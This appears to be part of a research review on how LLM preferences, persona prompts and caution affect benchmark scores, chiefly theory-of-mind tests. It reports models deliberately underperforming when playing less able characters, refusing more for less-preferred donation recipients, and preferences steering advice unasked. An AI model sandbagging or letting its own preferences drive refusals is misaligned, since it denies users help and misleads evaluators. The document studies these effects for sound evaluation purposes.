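Wang and colleagues use "preference" to mean a disposition to choose one thing over another. In this sense, a model can prefer metaphors to temperature conversions without enjoying metaphors or disliking conversions. Economists often treat people's preferences the same way, inferring them from what people buy without asking how they felt about buying it. With this definition, researchers can study models' choices without first deciding whether models are conscious. A model that picks a distressed person's question is disposed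 to help distressed people when it can choose, but it may feel no concern for them.

One objection is that treating a preference as a disposition to choose makes preferences too easy to have. A model that always picks the first option has such a disposition, but we wouldn't normally say that it prefers whatever comes first. The stability criteria rule this case out, because the model's choice changes when the researcher swaps the options. A harder case is a model whose consistent choices don't affect anything else it does.

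In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven models choose between outcomes such as saving lives in different countries. Scores based on these choices predicted 94 per cent of the choices set aside for testing. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and other texts for an imaginary competition, whose sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the text won. Promising an outcome that the model had ranked highly did not improve its writing. A panel of language models preferred the resulting text 51 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Urging the models to do well raised the figure to 77 per cent, so they were able to write better.

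A person who cared about saving those lives would probably try harder, though she might also doubt that the sponsor existed. The models did write worse when winning would fund something harmful, which suggests that the prize had some effect on their writing. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that preferences estimated from models' answers did not reliably predict the outcomes of games the models played. The mismatch was most consistent for the amount of money a model won for itself.

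These findings are compatible with those of Wang and colleagues, who studied which task a model chooses rather than how hard it works for a reward. On the dispositional view, a model can have a stable preference in one kind of situation and none in another. Researchers therefore need to report which options the model had and what followed from its choice.

### Whose preferences they are

A chatbot's replies come from a model playing a helpful assistant, and the same model can play characters with different preferences. The preferences that researchers measure may belong to the character rather than to the model. When Mazeika and colleagues had a model answer as various politicians, its rankings as Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at .98, but its rankings as Sanders and Donald Trump correlated at only .13.

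Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked for the source of these preferences inside two open models. They recorded each model's internal activity as it read a task, and fitted a simple formula to predict from this activity how much the model, as the usual assistant, would favour the task. In Gemma 3 27B, they also changed the model's choices between two tasks by adding the pattern they had found to its activity for one task and subtracting it from its activity for the other. At the strongest setting, the model chose the boosted task about 99 per cent of the time, but chose the same task 1 per cent of the time when they reversed the change.

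The researchers then told the model to play an evil character, whose preferences were slightly opposed to the assistant's (a correlation of −.15). The formula fitted to the assistant's choices still weakly predicted the evil character's preferences, with a correlation of .24. A formula that captured only the assistant's preferences should have produced a negative correlation. The model therefore seems to use some of the same internal activity to mark the preferences of whichever character it is playing. The researchers found no clear sign of an underlying preference that persisted across all the characters.

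A language model may have no preferences apart from those of the character it is playing, unlike an actor, who keeps his own attitude to money while playing a miser. If so, its preferences are stable only as long as it plays the same character. Tests that reword the question or swap the options will not detect this dependence unless they also change the character.

The preferences that matter to the charity may be those of the character callers talk to. The charity's instructions might give the chatbot a name, a cheerful personality and a rule against discussing medicine, and any of these could change which messages it favours. The charity would need to test the chatbot with those instructions in place, because a ranking from the model's default assistant might not apply.

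## How preferences change the reading of a score

A test-taker can score badly because it lacks an ability or because of how it prefers to answer. In 2023, one group of researchers found that GPT-4 did well on nearly every theory-of-mind test they gave it, but badly on the faux pas test. When the researchers rephrased one question, its errors disappeared.

### The question about the curtains

In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the largest chat version of Llama 2 false-belief tasks, Strange Stories and tests of irony, hints and faux pas. Each model took each test in 15 separate chats, and about 50 people took each test for comparison. The researchers also wrote new items for the published tests, because the original items might have been in the models' training data. GPT-4 matched or beat people on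 every test except faux pas, where it scored well below them.

In the story about the horrible curtains, the scored question was whether the visitor knew that the curtains were new. The answer scored as correct for this kind of question is always no. GPT-4 recognised that the remark would hurt, but it usually answered that the story did not make clear what the visitor knew. Only two of 349 answers were that the speaker did know.

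Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations. GPT-4 might have failed to infer what the visitor knew, generated several possibilities without ranking them, or ranked them but not chosen one because nothing in the story confirmed the most likely. To test these, they asked the models whether it was more likely that the visitor knew or didn't know. GPT-4 then answered every item correctly. GPT-3.5, which had got almost every item wrong, also improved greatly.

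Llama 2 beat people on the original faux pas test, although it was the weakest of the three models overall. A model that always answered "didn't know" would have a perfect score on both versions of the question, so the researchers wrote three versions of each of six new stories. One implied that the speaker knew, one implied that she didn't, and one gave no hint. GPT-4's answers followed the hints, as people's did. Llama 2 gave much the same answers when the story implied knowledge as when it gave no hint, so its high score on the original test probably came from a habit of attributing ignorance.

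GPT-4's caution is partly defensible, since the story never says what the visitor knew. But even when the story implied that the speaker knew, 17 of GPT-4's 90 answers expressed doubt, while none of the 298 human answers to those stories did. Strachan and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's efforts to stop its models from making things up also made them less likely to commit to a probable answer, but their experiments did not test the cause of the caution.

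The rephrased question asks which explanation is likelier, so it may also have prompted GPT-4 to weigh them for the first time. If so, the model had lacked the propensity to make the inference rather than the willingness to state it. The experiment rules out inability on these stories, but it can't distinguish between these two possibilities.

### Two models with the same score

A simple model shows why the rephrased question is so informative. It is only an illustration, and it assumes that a test-taker earns a point by inferring the answer and then committing to it, and earns nothing otherwise. If *i* is the chance of inferring the answer and *c* the chance of committing to it once inferred, then

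expected score = *i* × *c*

Suppose a cautious model infers 95 per cent of the answers but commits to only 60 per cent of those. A bold model infers 60 per cent and commits to 95 per cent. Their scores are identical:

cautious model: .95 × .60 = .57

bold model: .60 × .95 = .57

Now the researcher tells both models to choose the likelier of two answers, and both comply. The cautious model gets the 95 per cent it can infer, plus half of the remaining 5 per cent by guessing, which makes 97.5 per cent. The bold model gets 60 per cent plus half of the remaining 40, which makes 80. To remove the effect of guessing between two answers, the researcher can double the score and subtract 1:

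cautious model: 2 × .975 − 1 = .95

bold model: 2 × .80 − 1 = .60

This correction recovers what each model could infer, as long as a model that can't infer the answer is equally likely to pick either option. Llama 2 doesn't meet that condition. A model that always says "didn't know" scores 100 per cent on a test made up entirely of faux pas stories, and the correction leaves that score unchanged. If half the stories had the opposite answer, the model would score 50 per cent, which the correction would reduce to zero.

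Telling both models to list what each character has seen should have the opposite effect, since it improves inference but does little to increase commitment. If it raised the bold model's *i* to .95, that model's score would rise to 90 per cent, while the cautious model's would stay at 57 per cent.

Real instructions often ask for more than one thing at once. Holl-Etten, Schnaderbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Applied Theory of Mind and Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4 on faux pas in November 2023, seven months after Strachan and colleagues did. They told it to settle on the single most likely answer and to put itself in the characters' shoes. It scored 92 per cent in both English and German, compared with 95 per cent for adults in an earlier study. Holl-Etten and colleagues put GPT-4's score in the study by Strachan and colleagues at 60 per cent.

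The instructions are a likely reason for the difference, but the studies also differed in other ways. Holl-Etten and colleagues scored six questions per story instead of concentrating on one, and OpenAI may have updated GPT-4 between the studies. Holl-Etten and colleagues also counted uncertainty separately, whereas Strachan and colleagues marked uncertain answers wrong. GPT-4 used a word such as "maybe" in about 36 per cent of its English answers. If Holl-Etten and colleagues had marked all of those wrong, its score would have fallen from 92 per cent to between 56 and 64. That calculation overstates how much the scoring explains, because Strachan and colleagues got similar results when they gave credit for uncertain answers, and because answering "probably not" is different from answering that the story doesn't say.

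Commitment can also be measured by asking for probabilities. In an experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), models estimated how likely a character was to look in each of several containers. GPT-4o-mini gave the right container a probability of only 12 to 35 per cent and spread the rest across the others, as if the question were where the object could be. GPT-5 was almost perfect. The hesitation seen in 2023 is therefore a poor guide to newer models, but a percentage of correct answers still can't show whether a model misunderstood or held back from committing to an answer.

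Whether the charity choosing a chatbot should care about the difference depends on how stable the chatbot's caution is. If a chatbot correctly infers the feelings of 95 per cent of callers but acts on only 60 per cent of those inferences, 57 per cent of callers benefit. If an extra line in its instructions makes it act on 90 per cent, 86 per cent of callers benefit and the low score hardly matters. If no rewording reduces the caution, the charity should expect 57 per cent, even though the chatbot is capable of more.

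### Characters who score worse

Instructions can also change a score by giving the model a character to play. In *PHAnToM*, Tan, Yeo and colleagues (2024) told each of five small or old models to imagine having one of eight personality traits, such as agreeableness or psychopathy. They then asked it about conversations that some characters had partly missed. The model had to say whether a character knew a piece of information, whether she could answer a question about it, and what she believed.

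Llama 2's answers about whether a character could answer a question changed the most. The scores run from 0 to 100 and reflect performance on both "yes" and "no" items.

| Llama 2's character | Knows the information | Could answer the question | What she believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4 | 54.6 | 16.0 |
| Agreeable | 48.5 | 58.4 | 15.6 |
| Narcissistic | 52.3 | 32.8 | 17.2 |
| Machiavellian (manipulative) | 51.7 | 21.6 | 20.1 |
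| Psychopathic | 52.4 | 26.8 | 18.5 |

Tan and colleagues found that psychopathic and Machiavellian characters made Llama 2 much worse at one task and somewhat better at the other two. These results contradict their conclusion that such characters did worse on all the tasks, in line with research on people. On the task where Llama 2 got much worse, the agreeable character raised its score but lowered GPT-3.5's by 4.3 points. Falcon's scores hardly changed with any character.

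The score of 21.6 is also too low to be explained by a loss of ability alone. Random guessing on yes-or-no questions would score about 50. To do much worse, a model has to lean towards the wrong answer, for example by answering "no" nearly every time when the correct answer is usually "yes". The manipulative character may have made Llama 2 more likely to give one answer without affecting how well it kept track of who had heard what. Counting its "yes" and "no" answers would help to settle this.

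Changing a model's internal activity instead of its prompt produces a similar puzzle. In *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) strengthened or suppressed the parts of small open models that they had linked to each Big Five trait. All ten settings improved instruction-following, by 11 to 15 points on average, and worsened performance on a set of reasoning problems. High and low extraversion moved the scores in the same direction, so some of the effect probably comes from the intervention itself rather than the trait. In one model family, the effects on reasoning had mostly disappeared in the largest version (14 billion parameters). The tests mostly measured reasoning, knowledge and instruction-following, so the results are only indirect evidence about theory of mind.

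A model can also be asked to play a character less able than itself. In *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2024), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 played children aged one to six in 1,296 conversations with a parent. One task was a false-belief story in which Maxi's mother moves his chocolate from a cupboard to a drawer while he is out. In some conversations the researchers stated the child's age. In others they first asked the model to explain how theory of mind develops, or began with about a hundred lines from a real conversation with a child and left the age unstated.

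Models playing older children generally gave more correct answers and used longer sentences, as real older children do. GPT-4 sometimes did too well for the age it was playing, and often answered the chocolate question correctly even as a one-year-old. In one conversation, a model playing a two-year-old gave the correct answer, "cupboard", and added a note that a child this young would get the question wrong. The model had tried to answer incorrectly and gave the right answer by mistake, so the answer alone would have been misleading about both the character and the model.

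Models do not always succeed in playing a less able character. Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, told models to take a reading test as a typical Norwegian pupil of ten or eleven who may not always answer correctly. Real pupils aged about eight to eleven averaged 69 per cent. GPT-5.4 scored 97 per cent, and the more capable models were generally further from the pupils. One possible reason for the contrast is that psychologists have written so much about how small children fail false-belief tasks that a model can reproduce their mistakes, while nobody has described in such detail which reading questions a ten-year-old gets wrong.

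The character a model plays affects high and low scores differently. A model that can keep track of what Maxi saw can play a child who can't, but a model without the ability can't play a child who has it, unless it guesses or has memorised the story. A high score on new stories is therefore fairly good evidence of ability under any prompt, while a low score is weak evidence of inability until researchers have tried other characters and asked the model to do its best. This also applies to tests without a persona prompt, because the usual assistant is a character too. Milička and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that every test of a model is really a test of the examiner's skill in defining a suitable character.

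### Preferences and effort

A model might also do worse on a test because doing well has consequences it prefers to avoid. Kyllonen and Kell recommend giving all test-takers the same incentives for this reason, but a model may have preferences the researcher doesn't know about. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in five leading models, which they did not name.

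One study measured how much language models favoured 72 possible recipients of donations, both by asking about pairs and by asking for a complete ranking of 36. The two methods agreed closely, with correlations of .91 to .92. The researchers then started new conversations in which a user needed help, without ever telling the models to act on their preferences.

| What the researchers measured | Relation to the model's preferences |
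|---|---|
| Which of two recipients the model advised the user to support | Correlations of .94 to .98 in all five models |
| How the model divided an imaginary $100,000 | Correlations of .80 to .91 in all five |
| Refusals to give advice about donations | More refusals for less-preferred recipients in all five |
| Accuracy on a reading test that earned money for a recipient | Higher for preferred recipients in two models, slightly lower in one, no clear relation in two |
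| Success on longer tasks with tools | No significant relation in any model |

Asking which recipient a model prefers is nearly the same as asking which one a user should support, so the strong correlations for advice show that the preferences hold across a change of wording and a new conversation. Performance on an unrelated task is a harder test, and the effect there was tiny. In the model with the clearest relation, accuracy on the reading test rose from 88.9 per cent for the least-preferred recipients to 89.5 per cent for the most-preferred.

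The longer tasks can't rule out an effect of that size. On the larger set, each model made 1,325 attempts for its five favourite recipients and as many for its five least favourite. If about half the attempts succeed and each counts as independent, the smallest difference that researchers have an 80 per cent chance of detecting is about

2.8 × √(2 × .25 / 1,325) = .054

or 5 percentage points. Slama and colleagues also kept the models' reasoning to a minimum, so the results may not apply to a model that has time to consider who benefits.

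Other evidence on effort is mixed. Zhou and Ackerman found that rewards a model had ranked highly did not improve its writing, but calling it "world-class" instead of "skilled" did, and judges preferred the result 61 per cent of the time. *Value Leakage* (2026), however, reports that models' persistence on a long task depended on who would receive a donation. Persistence reflects effort more directly than accuracy does, and a model could keep trying for longer without succeeding more often.

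Refusals may distort scores more than effort does. Suppose a model is right on 89 per cent of the questions it answers, but refuses one question in ten when the money would go to a group it ranks low. If the researcher counts refusals as errors, the model's score falls to 80 per cent, a much bigger drop than any that Slama and colleagues found in accuracy. The reasons a model gives for refusing may not identify the cause. With recipients it ranked low, one of the five models was more likely to object that answering would be cheating.

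### Three kinds of answer on a trait scale

To interpret a model's answers on a self-report scale, researchers have to compare them with one another and with what the model does. Suppose they ask a chatbot how often it finds out what happened before giving an upset user advice. They ask in 30 separate conversations, rewording the question and reversing the order of the options. They also read 200 of its ordinary replies to upset users.

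If the chatbot nearly always says it "often" asks what happened, and it does so in most of its replies, the researchers can use its answer to predict how it will treat similar users under the same instructions. They should first check several habits to see whether its answers are lower for things it seldom does, because a chatbot that answers "often" to everything will be right about whatever it does often.

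Even a good match between what a model says and what it does doesn't establish the reason for the match. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how motivating models said they found various tasks and which tasks they chose. In the LessWrong discussion *do llms have desires*, a reader cites that research as evidence that models' preferences drive their behaviour. A researcher replies that a model's report of how much it likes a task may be a prediction of how well it will perform. Similarly, a chatbot's accurate answer about upset users helps the charity know what to expect, but doesn't show whether the chatbot cares about them or understands what they say.

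The chatbot might instead answer "often" every time but hardly ever ask. Han and colleagues and Contreras both found models whose consistent self-descriptions predicted their behaviour poorly. Researchers can then report how the model describes itself, which helps them study what post-training teaches models to say, but the charity should ignore the answer when choosing a chatbot. People may act on mistaken beliefs about themselves. The closest equivalent for a model is acting on a self-description from earlier in the same conversation, as in the sycophancy results of Kocielnik and colleagues.

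If a chatbot answers "often" to one wording of a question and "never" to another, its answers don't support any claim about a trait. Averaging them makes this worse, because it produces "sometimes", an answer the chatbot never gave. Researchers can still find out what changes the answer. If the answer depends on the order of the options, they have found a response habit. If it depends on the character the chatbot is playing, each character may have a stable answer of its own. The chatbot may also behave consistently even though its self-description is inconsistent, in which case researchers should report the behaviour and drop the questionnaire.

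It is tempting to treat a stable answer as a valid one, but stability only limits how wrong a measure has to be. A bathroom scale that is stuck at 70 kilos gives the same reading every time, whoever stands on it. In terms of the earlier formula, if a questionnaire has a reliability of .95 and the measure of behaviour has a reliability of .80, the highest correlation to expect between them is

√(.95 × .80) = .87

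These figures are compatible with a zero or negative correlation, and for Contreras's very reliable questionnaire the correlation was close to zero on average.

Stable choices should also be interpreted with caution. Wang and colleagues found that models had clear preferences among the tasks they could choose, but Mahajan and colleagues found that apparent preferences can depend on whether a model is allowed to answer "it depends". If a charity's chatbot reliably picks messages from frightened callers, that preference matters to the charity, but the chatbot may still misread the callers. The charity needs a test with correct answers to find out whether it does.

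### What to report beside a score

| What to report | How it can change the reading |
|---|---|
| The exact instructions, and whether "can't tell" was an allowed answer | GPT-4 went from far below people to a perfect score on faux pas when the question asked what was likelier |
| Wrong, uncertain and refused answers, counted separately | A cautious model and a bold one can both score 57 per cent |
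| Scores on control items with the opposite answer | Llama 2 beat people on faux pas, apparently by habitually attributing ignorance |
| The character the model was playing, and its scores as at least one other | A manipulative character cut one of Llama 2's scores from 54.6 to 21.6 and raised two others |
| Scores with and without a request to do its best | A large gain points to low effort or propensity, and a small one to a limit on ability |
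| What the model believed would follow from a good score | Preferences changed accuracy by less than a point in Slama and colleagues' study, but also affected refusals |
| For self-reports, the spread of answers across wordings, option orders and conversations | An average can hide answers that contradict each other |
| For self-reports, the match with behaviour in separate conversations | A very reliable questionnaire can say almost nothing about behaviour |
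| The version of the model and the date of the test | Results for GPT-4 in 2023 do not describe GPT-5 |
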